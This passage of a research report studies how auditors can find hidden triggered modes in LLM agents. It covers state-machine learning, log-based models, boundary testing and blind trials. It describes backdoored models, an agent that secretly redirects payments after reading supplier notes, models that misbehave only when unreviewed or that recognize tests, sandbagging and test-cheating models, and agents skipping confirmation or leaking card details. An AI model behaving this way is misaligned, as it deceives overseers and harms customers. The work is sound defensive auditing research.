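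On 328 models that mostly described step-by-step processes, the method was much less effective and needed more equivalence queries than L\*. Many agent tasks are also sequential, such as checking an identity, getting approval and then paying. The experiments also assumed that every equivalence query returned the shortest possible counterexample, which an auditor cannot guarantee.

The compositional learner may also miss hidden modes, because it treats symbols as independent until a counterexample shows that they interact. A hidden mode may be an unexpected interaction of this kind, as when a supplier note changes a later payment. L\* might find the combination by accident among its millions of queries, but the compositional learner runs far fewer, so it relies more on a separate search for counterexamples. It seems best suited to separate parts of the harness, such as a login system and a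 calendar, with extra tests that deliberately combine them.

### How large a model is realistic

The largest learned models come from simulations or from targets whose code the researchers could inspect. Models of real systems learned from the outside are much smaller:

| Target | States | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.0.1g in a laboratory, 7 inputs | 16 | 31 minutes |
| Live TLS servers, 40 to 60 inputs | up to 39 | up to 24 hours for the first alphabet and 72 for the second, plus the later alphabets |
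| Program that reported which code each test ran | 7,402 | 16 minutes, after a day of fuzzing |
| Simulated producers and consumers | 30,344 | 2,454 membership and 34 equivalence queries |

Kruger and colleagues say that learning a complete model of a large real system is often infeasible within a day. Henry and colleagues put the practical limit for standard algorithms at a few hundred input and output symbols. An agent is slower and less predictable than a TLS server, so a first audit should probably aim for a model with a few dozen states at most and about ten symbols.

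## Models built from recorded and exploratory runs of AI agents

An auditor who can't afford tens of thousands of chosen tests may still have access to tens of thousands of old conversations, because companies often log what their agents do. Building a state machine from these logs costs almost nothing. The auditor can also hold a few dozen new conversations to explore tasks that the logs cover poorly. Researchers have tried both approaches on LLM agents since late 2025. None of them was looking for hidden triggers, so the best way to predict how a method would handle one is to look at how it builds its model.

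### Merging runs by their last step

Building a model from logs usually starts with a tree. Each run begins at the root, and two runs share a branch until their steps differ. The tree reproduces the log exactly but doesn't cover runs that depart from it. To generalize, the program merges nodes into states, and the merging rule determines how much information about earlier steps the model can retain.

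*Automata from Agent Traces* labels each step with an activity, such as a user message or the name of the tool that the agent called, and merges all nodes that end in the same activity. The result is a directly-follows graph, a model long used in business process analysis. It has a starting state and one state per activity, with an arrow from A to B if B ever came immediately after A. The program then deletes any arrow that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

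The researchers applied this to twelve public collections of agent runs, including coding, web browsing and customer service. The collections had 6 to 42 activities, so the machines had 7 to 43 states, and each took less than a second to build. On runs not used to build them, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of the steps on average. They rejected almost all runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, which shows that they don't accept just any sequence. Such small machines work because an agent's last step helps a lot in predicting its next one. In the three collections where the researchers measured this, knowing the previous activity removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next.

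The merging rule is a serious problem for finding hidden modes. Suppose the log comes from the refund agent, which pays another account once it has read two supplier notes and the customer has given identity details. Every history that ends in a refund request leads to the same state, whether the agent has read two notes or none. The model has three possible next steps from that state: asking for identity, paying the customer and paying another account. If 10 of 1,000 logged refund requests ended with a payment to another account, the model gives that outcome a 1% chance after any refund request. An auditor would see that the payments happened, but not that they depended on the notes.

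More data doesn't help, because the program merges normal and triggered histories by construction. The number of states doesn't help either, because it always equals the number of activities plus one, so the unexplained extra state that exposed flaws in TLS can't appear. The bad payments may not even be visible. If the activity is only the name of the payment tool, as in the customer-service collections, payments to the right and wrong accounts have the same label. If the agent redirected only one payment in the whole log, the last step of the construction would normally delete the arrow.

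*Automata from Agent Traces* does prove a guarantee, but a limited one. If every transition appears in at least a fraction p of runs, and there are r transitions, then the method finds them all with probability 1 − δ after

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

independent runs. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 693 runs. By the same formula, a transition that appears in one run in 10,000 requires about 69,300.

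### What frequencies can add

The machines were more useful for predicting whether a run would fail. The researchers replayed each run through the machine and recorded how often it visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how surprising its transitions were. They then trained a classifier on runs already marked as successes or failures. Its best AUROC was 0.94, meaning the classifier rated a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time, while random guessing would score 0.5. On 1,000 runs labeled safe or unsafe, the score was 0.89.

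Almost all of this came from frequencies and other details of the run, not the machine's shape. The share of a run that the machine could follow predicted failure no better than chance. On the customer-service tasks, successful and failed runs produced identical diagrams. A hidden mode that reuses familiar steps may likewise change only how often they occur. But the classifier learned from labeled failures, and an auditor searching for an unknown mode has no labeled examples of it.

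One machine built from the runs of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could follow every step that each model took on the customer-service tasks, but it included transitions from all four. In a better test, machines built from one model's runs still followed 96% to 99% of another model's steps on average. The researchers conclude that the harness and tasks shape the structure more than the model does. If swapping one honest model for another has little effect on the diagram, a backdoored model that calls the same tools in a familiar order could probably pass an audit too.

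### Merging runs by what happens next

Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, also starts with a tree, but it merges two nodes only if the runs continue from them in similar ways. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, used it to model an LLM agent that tests the security of computers. Their models are Markov chains, state machines in which each transition has a probability. Alergia builds one as follows:

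1. It arranges the runs in a tree and counts how many pass through each branch.
2. It takes two nodes with the same label and compares how often each next step follows them.
3. If those frequencies are close enough, it makes the same comparison further down both branches.
4. If it finds no significant difference anywhere, it merges the two nodes and adds their counts. Otherwise they remain separate states.
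5. When no more nodes can merge, it divides the counts on each state's outgoing transitions by their total to get probabilities.

The resulting model can have several states that end in the same activity, unlike a directly-follows graph. For the refund agent, a refund request after two notes could have its own state, because a different payment follows it.

The agent's raw commands and their output were too varied for this, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had a language model simplify them. The model first proposed categories for the actions and for the results across all the runs, then merged categories that meant nearly the same thing. Finally, it went through each run again and labeled every step with one action category and one result category. The researchers collected 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, with at most 20 turns per run.

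The Markov chains exposed habits that are hard to see in a single transcript. On one machine, every recorded path led to success, but after the agent found the weakness it needed, it exploited that weakness immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. The chain also showed a point where the agent often produced malformed commands. To test whether the chains contain useful knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to suggest one step at a time to a much smaller language model. The smaller model's success rate rose from 1 run in 60 to 23 in 60. This is decent evidence that the chains capture useful information about the task, but the experiment included no hidden triggers.

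Twenty runs would seldom be enough to separate a triggered history from a normal one. Alergia usually compares frequencies with the Hoeffding formula given earlier. Suppose each run contains one payment, and the trigger changes the payment every time. With α = 0.05, the test could separate the two histories only if at least 5 of the 20 runs contained the trigger. With the stricter setting of 0.005, which *Automata from Agent Traces* used when it ran Alergia for comparison, the test could not separate them however the 20 runs were divided. Three triggered runs would be enough if the log also held 1,000 normal runs and α were 0.05.

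This calculation assumes that the triggering note has a different label from other notes. The second stage of the simplification could easily give them the same label, since a note about a change of auditor and a note about new offices are both routine news about a supplier. The two histories would then be identical in the log, and Alergia could not separate them. An auditor should keep the original categories and rerun the algorithm with finer ones if a forbidden action turns up.

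Alergia also produced larger models, with up to six times as many states as the directly-follows graphs on the collections in *Automata from Agent Traces*. These models were mostly worse at predicting failure because each state had fewer observations. Some of the extra states may still be useful in an audit, because they show that earlier events affect what happens next.

Large models are hard to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cut one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They simplified another by keeping only the most probable transitions from each state. This second method is a poor fit for auditing because it would delete rare behavior first. The path method is more promising if the auditor looks for paths to a forbidden action instead of success. For a payment agent, it could find the recorded routes to a payment to the wrong account.

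### Exploring an agent through conversation

Logs contain only what users did. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to choose what to say to the agent. Its tool, AgentEval, can only reset the agent, send it a message and read the reply. AgentEval looks for workflow boundaries, which are points where the agent should check something before continuing, such as asking for confirmation before it cancels a booking.

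For most agents, AgentEval began with 12 conversations of up to six turns. The first four followed fixed plans, such as asking what the agent could do and completing an ordinary task. For the rest, a language model read the earlier conversations and chose to explore behavior they had covered poorly. It then labeled each reply with an activity, and ordinary code connected the activities into a directly-follows graph. AgentEval went through the graph's nodes and wrote up to 50 boundary tests. Each test replayed a known route if it needed one, then changed something, such as withdrawing a cancellation at the moment of confirmation. A separate language model read each transcript and decided whether the agent had passed.

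Lin and colleagues ran this five times on each of four customer-service agents:

| Agent | Distinct boundaries tested | Without the graph | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 | 36.4 | 3% |
| Retail | 42.6 | 36.2 | 4% |
| Banking | 42.4 | 39.0 | 7% |
| Telecom | 38.8 | 38.2 | 4% |

The graph made a clear difference for the airline and almost none for telecom, where the gain is much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Nobody has a complete list of the boundaries, so we can't tell from these counts what share the tests covered.

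The false-alarm rates look lower than they should because another language model, with access to the agents' code, classified each reported failure as real or false. It classified 81 failures from the boundary tests as real, but Lin and colleagues could confirm only 43 of them by hand. Counting the other 38 as false alarms would roughly double the overall rate.

The confirmed failures are still an impressive result for a method that has access only to the chat. The airline agent canceled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. When a customer gave the wrong security details for a new debit card, the banking agent revealed the correct ones. Boundary testing took less than two hours per agent on average, including the exploration.

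To measure fault detection, Lin and colleagues also changed one reply in each of 89 transcripts so that it contained a wrong value or skipped a required check. The judge detected 74.3 of these faults on average. When they changed the agents themselves, the tests detected 28.0 of 32 agents with an altered rule in the prompt and 17.0 of 29 with a tool that returned or saved wrong data. Some of the tool faults went undetected because the retail agent worked out the right value from context.

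These detection rates are weak evidence of how well AgentEval would find hidden triggers. The researchers planted each fault in something an existing test covered, then ran the related tests, so nobody had to discover what would set it off. They also chose faults that would be visible in the conversation. AgentEval couldn't detect an agent that sent a payment elsewhere but reported it as usual.

Like the graph built from logs, this graph can't distinguish between histories that end in the same activity, because they share a node. A test runs a particular history, so it could trigger a hidden mode, but the graph gives no reason to try another route to a node that a test has already covered.

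Lin and colleagues describe their aim as "effective testing rather than exhaustive learning", and say that a conversational agent does not answer the queries that active learning needs. The aim is sensible on a small budget, but the claim about queries is too strong, because AgentEval already does everything that an output query requires. Only the equivalence query is unavailable, as it is for a TLS server.

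### Choosing tasks on which two models disagree

Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, choose their inputs more systematically. They give an AI system tasks in a simulator and learn rules that describe when it can do each task and what else may happen. In their example, a robot starts with a vacuum cleaner and enough charge. Half the time it cleans the room and drains its battery, a quarter of the time it cleans the room and ends up at the charger, and the rest of the time it drains its battery without finishing.

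Their program starts with random exploration and then keeps two models that both fit everything seen so far. The pessimistic model applies each rule only in situations where the program has observed it, while the optimistic model applies the rule wherever no observation contradicts it. The program then searches for a plan on which the two models predict different outcomes, similar to how L# picks an input sequence that separates two possible states. It runs the plan several times and updates both models. It stops when time runs out or when 20 plans in a row have revealed nothing new.

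The systems they tested included GPT-4.1-mini moving through a small grid with locked doors, and a simulated robot arm that used Llama-3.1-8B to select its actions. In the grid, the learned model's predictions were about 60% closer to the agent's behavior than those of a model learned by random exploration. The improvement was smaller for the robot arm, about 20%, which the researchers attribute to the arm's very random behavior. The rules also exposed side effects. When the robot had to put a green block on a yellow one, it succeeded about 6% of the time and picked up the whole tower 40% of the time.

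A result particularly relevant to triggers comes from a simulated emergency-response task, where the system could reach some outcomes only through specific sequences of actions. The program found those sequences consistently, but random exploration didn't.

However, Bramblett and colleagues assume that the program can observe the full state of the environment, and they define an AI system as one whose behavior depends only on that state and the current task. Their models could represent a supplier note that remains in a database if the vocabulary has a term for it. But if the note remains only in the agent's memory, the agent will behave differently in identical environments depending on whether it has read the note, and the models can only represent that difference as chance. Their correctness proof shows that the two models converge on the true one if the vocabulary can express the true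 model and the program has observed every possible effect, which is certain only with unlimited samples.

### What each method leaves out

| Method | Chooses inputs | Can represent hidden memory | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automata from Agent Traces* | No | No, only the last activity | Finds all transitions that are common enough in similar runs |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | No | Yes, if the runs show its effect often enough | None given |
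| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Not in the graph | None |
| Bramblett and colleagues | Yes | Only what is visible in the environment | Correct with unlimited samples and an adequate vocabulary |

Active learning of a Mealy machine both chooses its inputs and can represent memory that the auditor can't see. None of the methods in this section does both, which is the main reason to use active learning despite the resources it requires.

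An auditor with a small budget could combine the cheaper methods. A language model could hold exploratory conversations, as in AgentEval, including a few dozen built around suspected triggers. Alergia could then build the state machine from these conversations and the company's logs. This would at least make it possible for triggered histories to form their own state. The logs can also help an auditor who does run active learning. If the mapper can translate a logged conversation into symbols, and the agent did something in it that the current hypothesis doesn't predict, the auditor has a possible counterexample that can be checked with one rerun.

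### The state of published evidence

No one appears to have published a case of using active automata learning with conformance tests to find hidden triggers in an LLM agent. A single search of one archive on 6 December 2026, limited to preprints posted since June 2025, found no audit of this kind, and its top result was the paper by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues. The search could have missed a paper that uses different terms, and it didn't cover unpublished work inside companies.

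Nobody in the closest experiments ran the whole procedure on an agent with a planted trigger, so there are no measurements of the procedure's detection rate or cost. Menaged and colleagues used LLM agents as learners, not targets, and da Silva and Yovine modeled transformers without tools or memory. Huang and colleagues built backdoored agents that would make good targets, but did not run the whole procedure on them.

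## Confirm a suspected hidden mode and validate the audit

The learned machine may have more states than anyone expected, though most of the extra ones probably have a harmless explanation. The auditor has to pick out the states worth investigating, show that the agent behaves as the machine predicts, and then find out why.

### Flag states that need an explanation

An auditor can begin as Maehren and colleagues did with TLS, by tracing routine jobs through the learned machine and listing the states they never use. This would flag a mode that starts only after an unusual input, such as a date ten years ahead. It fails on the refund agent, where routine jobs can pass through all six states because supplier notes, identity checks and refund requests are all everyday events.

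It helps to list the inputs that should not affect an agent's behavior. If notes should never affect a payment, then two states that differ only in how many notes the agent has read should behave identically. The auditor can compute the shortest input sequence that produces different replies from the two states. For the unverified states with no notes and one note, that sequence is x v r. This check flags the one-note state even though its reply to each individual input is normal.

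A path that leaves the normal workflow and later rejoins it is alarming in TLS but usually legitimate in an agent, because customers change their minds and return to abandoned requests. The auditor should flag such a path only if it skips a required step. Maehren and colleagues' program includes a suitable check, which labels each permitted state with what has happened in the session so far and reports a problem if two paths with different histories reach the same state. For example, if an agent reaches the same state whether a customer gives valid identity details or just insists three times, it is treating a persistent customer as a verified one. A search for extra states would miss this problem because the warning sign is a missing state.

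To compare the agent with an earlier version, a program can feed the same inputs to both learned machines, shortest sequences first, until their outputs differ. For the two-state and six-state refund models, it examines at most 12 pairs of states and finds a sequence of four inputs that produces different outputs. This takes no queries to the agent, but the auditor should then run the sequence on both versions of the agent, because one of the models may be wrong. *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations* (Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) notes that some earlier comparisons of protocol models skipped this step. It also points out that a comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share, so a mode present since the first release would not show up.

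### Match the machine against known faults

Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues automated the search with a catalogue of bug patterns. Each pattern is a small state machine that follows the messages and enters a "bug" state if a particular fault occurs. One describes a server that asks for the client's certificate and completes the handshake without receiving it. As in black-box checking, the program finds message sequences on which the learned model predicts the fault and tries them on the real server, shortest first.

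On ten versions of DTLS servers, the program found all 22 faults that researchers had found by reading the diagrams, and seven they had missed. For an agent, one pattern might describe making a payment without first checking identity, and another might describe refusing an action and then taking it.

A catalogue covers only the faults someone thought of. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues also tried a general pattern that flags any departure from the permitted order. On one DTLS client, it found the same seven faults as the specific patterns but needed 26,965 tests instead of seven. For an agent, at six turns per test and one cent per turn, the general pattern would cost about $1,600 and the specific patterns 42 cents.

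Specific patterns can also discard history they need. Maehren and colleagues criticize one that resets whenever the server sends a new hello message. If a faulty server sent a hello at the wrong moment, the reset would erase the record that the client still had to prove it owned its certificate. An agent pattern that resets with each new session would similarly miss an instruction saved in one session that takes effect in the next.

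### Replay the path and shorten it

The first check on any candidate is to replay it after a full reset, using the exact wording the mapper saved, and to run the same sequence without the suspected trigger equally often. An audit report should give the rate of the suspected behavior with and without the trigger, as Huang and colleagues do for every backdoor they install. Someone should also read the transcripts, because automated labels can be wrong. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, and used a language model to label the results. The language model's labels differed from their own on 5 of 50 conversations, and all five were false alarms.

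A failed replay doesn't prove that the agent lacks the suspected mode. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues' program couldn't reproduce one suspected fault in a server called Scandium. The server had nearly completed a forbidden handshake, but rejected the last message because the test program had calculated its hash differently. When the researchers corrected the hash by hand, the handshake succeeded.

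If the replay works, the auditor can shorten the sequence by removing one input at a time. Suppose a random test of the refund agent, r x v v x r, ends with a payment to another account:

| Input removed | Sequence tested | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| first r | x v v x r | another account | leave it out |
| first x | v v x r | customer | put it back |
| first v | x v x r | another account | leave it out |
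| remaining v | x x r | asks for identity | put it back |
| second x | x v r | customer | put it back |

This leaves x v x r. In general, the auditor should repeat the process until a full pass removes nothing, because an input that mattered in the longer sequence may not matter in the shorter one. If the agent redirects only half its payments in the hidden mode, the auditor should run each shortened sequence about five times. A single redirected payment shows that the removed input was unnecessary. If all five runs look normal by chance, the auditor keeps an unnecessary input, and the reported trigger is too long but still valid.

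Removing inputs to find the trigger is misleading when a mode starts at the ninth turn, because removing any earlier turn delays the mode and makes every turn seem essential. The auditor should also try replacing each input with a neutral one. If removals have an effect but replacements don't, the trigger is the number of turns.

The auditor can then test near misses to find the trigger's boundary. For the payment agent, these might be a note about an auditor's new address, a note about a change of bank, and a paraphrase of the original note. The auditor should also send the same messages to a trusted model, because unusual prompts can draw odd answers from any model. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor full knowledge of the politician and the trigger, it drew loyal-looking behavior from their smallest trained model in 40% of audits, and similar behavior from the original model,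 before that training, in 70%.

### Find the part responsible

Swapping the model and the harness separately helps to locate the mode:

| Suspect model, trusted harness | Trusted model, suspect harness | Likely location |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves | Normal | The model's weights |
| Normal | Misbehaves | The harness, including its prompts and memory |
| Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Both, or a message that misleads any model |
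| Normal | Normal | A combination of that model and that harness |

The third row would include a supplier note with instructions that most models follow. Following them is a serious weakness, but not a hidden mode of one model.

The swap is informative only if the auditor knows which model is running, and the provider can substitute another model without notice. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model from the pattern of its tool calls. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions tested. When the provider had only added its own system prompt, *AgentProv* wrongly reported a substitution in 7% of cases, compared with 67% and 53% for two text-based tests.

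Once the auditor knows which part is responsible, four explanations remain:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Labeling error | The raw tool calls are normal, and only the mapper's label is strange |
| Ordinary bug | The mode follows the harness, and a developer can point to the faulty code |
| Learned quirk | The mode follows the model, related topics also set it off, and nobody benefits |
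| Planted trigger | Somebody benefits, near misses have no effect, and the training or change records contain something unexplained |

The last two are hard to separate by behavior alone. A sharp boundary suggests that somebody trained the model on near misses, but a planted trigger can also have a blurred boundary. One of Lamerton and Roger's models, trained with near misses, misbehaved in 1.5% of conversations where the condition was absent, while a version trained without them misbehaved in 22%. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in several language models for a public puzzle, and the warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that general mentions of pi often set it off as well.

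If the developer retrains the model to remove the mode, the auditor should test for any change in behavior, not just the original action. Huang and colleagues installed a second backdoor over an existing one, hoping to overwrite it. In some models, the first trigger still worked but now caused the second backdoor's action, so those models would have passed a retest for the first action alone.

### A blind trial of the whole audit

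None of this shows how often the complete procedure would find a hidden mode. A trial could measure that on agents with known, harmless modes, such as paying a second test account in a simulated bank.

1. One team builds four agents for each of the nine kinds of trigger in the earlier table, which makes 36. It also builds 36 clean agents.
2. The team checks that each trigger works, that the agent behaves normally without it, and that general ability hasn't dropped. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* makes the last comparison against models fine-tuned without poisoned data. The clean agents should go through the same kind of fine-tuning, so that the auditors can't recognize them by its absence.
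3. The team gives each agent a random code. The auditors don't know which agents are clean or how many there are.
4. Separate groups audit every agent by model learning, by random conversations and with an LLM auditor. Each audit has the same budget, say $500, including the cost of any helper models.
5. Before learning the answers, each group submits a verdict on every agent and, for each mode it reports, the exact messages that set it off. The builders replay those messages. A mode counts as found only if the planted action appears.

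Some clean agents should have a harmless extra state, such as one that asks for more proof after a failed identity check. Otherwise, a method that reports every unexplained state would look better than it is. False alarms arise easily, as Jane Street's puzzle shows. According to tushard, the firm listed several oddities in its models that were not the planted backdoors, including unexpected German text.

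The main measures would be the share of planted modes found, the share of clean agents wrongly reported as having a hidden mode, and the cost per mode, which is total spending divided by the number of different modes found. Total spending must include clean agents, since a real auditor can't skip them. If a method used its full $36,000 and found 18 modes, the cost per mode would be $2,000. Running all three methods at full budget would cost $108,000.

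A trial of this size could compare the methods overall but would reveal little about each kind of trigger. A method that found all four agents with one kind of trigger might still have a true success rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Zero false alarms among the 36 clean agents would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8%.

If the builders supply an alphabet that contains every trigger, the trial tests only learning and search. The trial tests the whole audit when the auditors write their own alphabet, but most failures may then come from missing symbols. Model learning is worth running both ways, because a large gap between the results would show that better alphabets matter more than better learners.

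### What rival methods have found

Researchers have measured several other methods on planted behaviors, though mostly in chat models without tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audit each of their models 16 times with each set of tools and make up to ten guesses after each audit. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of audits. The best prompt-generating tool raised this to 58.0%. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%. A stronger investigator would probably do better.

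Some failures came from misreading good evidence. One planted behavior made the model more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Transcript summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. A learned state machine could show the change turn by turn if its output alphabet included tone.

Lamerton and Roger's models were much harder to catch. They misbehaved in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, but five prompting techniques, with 30 attempts each, found nothing in any model until the auditor knew the politician's name. Even then, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time. The techniques found nothing when the auditor knew the condition but not the name, so knowing the trigger isn't enough if the tests don't reproduce the situation properly.

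Automated prompt search works best when the auditor can describe the behavior. An earlier search on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would also learn the first behavior more easily than the other two. They trained it on examples that openly showed each behavior while letting only 5% of the trainable parameters change. The false claims about code reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced, and the other two behaviors stayed at zero. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger for this test, but does need a good guess about the behavior.

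The activation-matching method of Haselhorst and colleagues requires neither, but it does require the weights and a trusted model for comparison. Its results vary widely. On the earlier scale, where a perfect ranking scores 1, the top ten prompt groups scored 0.83 for a model that deliberately did badly on tests, 1 for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and 0 for possible political censorship in a DeepSeek model. However, the coding model's training had concentrated on the topic of the one relevant group. The method returns a list of suspicious prompts, so somebody still has to work out the trigger.

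That last step is often the hardest. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested several techniques and found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. In the Jane Street puzzle, contestants had the full weights of three models with 671 billion parameters each. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon says random prompting didn't quite work. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how prompting failed and examining the models' internals then solved some of them. One official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid simulation, which few people would think to include in an alphabet.

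| Method | What the auditor needs | Where it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| LLM auditor | Chat access | Behavior that appears in fairly ordinary conversations |
| Prompt search | Chat access and a description of the behavior | Triggers that fit in one message |
| Limited fine-tuning | Permission to train the model, and examples of the behavior | A suspected behavior with an unknown trigger |
| Activation matching | The weights and a trusted model | Unknown behavior tied to a recognizable topic or format |
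| Model learning | A reliable reset and a symbol for every part of the trigger | Modes that depend on order, memory or the harness |

The last row is what we expect from how the method works, since nobody has compared the method with the others on the same agents. An auditor who has the agent's weights should probably use activation matching before choosing the alphabet.

### Agents that recognize tests

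System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, describe growing signs that models recognize when someone is testing them. In model learning, this recognition is an extra input that the auditor doesn't control. If the agent treats every query as a test, the learner can build a consistent state machine that describes only the agent's behavior under test.

As a simple version of the problem, Kane and colleagues built five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 attempts each, drew out the hidden behavior no more often than in clean control models. But limited fine-tuning separated each model from its control without using the system prompt cue.

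If the auditor's alphabet had included a symbol for "nobody reviews the answers", a learner could have reached the mode in one step. Such symbols are easy to add and worth including, but many other details can reveal a test, such as invented company names, an empty mailbox, or payments that never cause a complaint. The learner's own queries are also suspicious, because few real customers would prove their identity three times and then ask for nothing.

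More repetitions help only if the agent recognizes some runs as tests and not others. Suppose an agent has a reliable trigger but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of the test runs, the auditor needs 29 runs of the right sequence, the same number as for any behavior that appears 10% of the time. If it recognizes all of them, more runs won't reveal the hidden mode.

The auditor can make tests less recognizable by starting from real conversations, using realistic records and files, and inserting the chosen inputs where they would normally occur. After the audit, the developer can keep checking the learned state machine against logged customer conversations. Suppose the agent redirects a payment for a customer but pays correctly whenever the auditor replays the conversation. The mapper may have missed a detail, or the agent may have recognized the replay. Either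 way, the clean result no longer applies to that sequence in real use.
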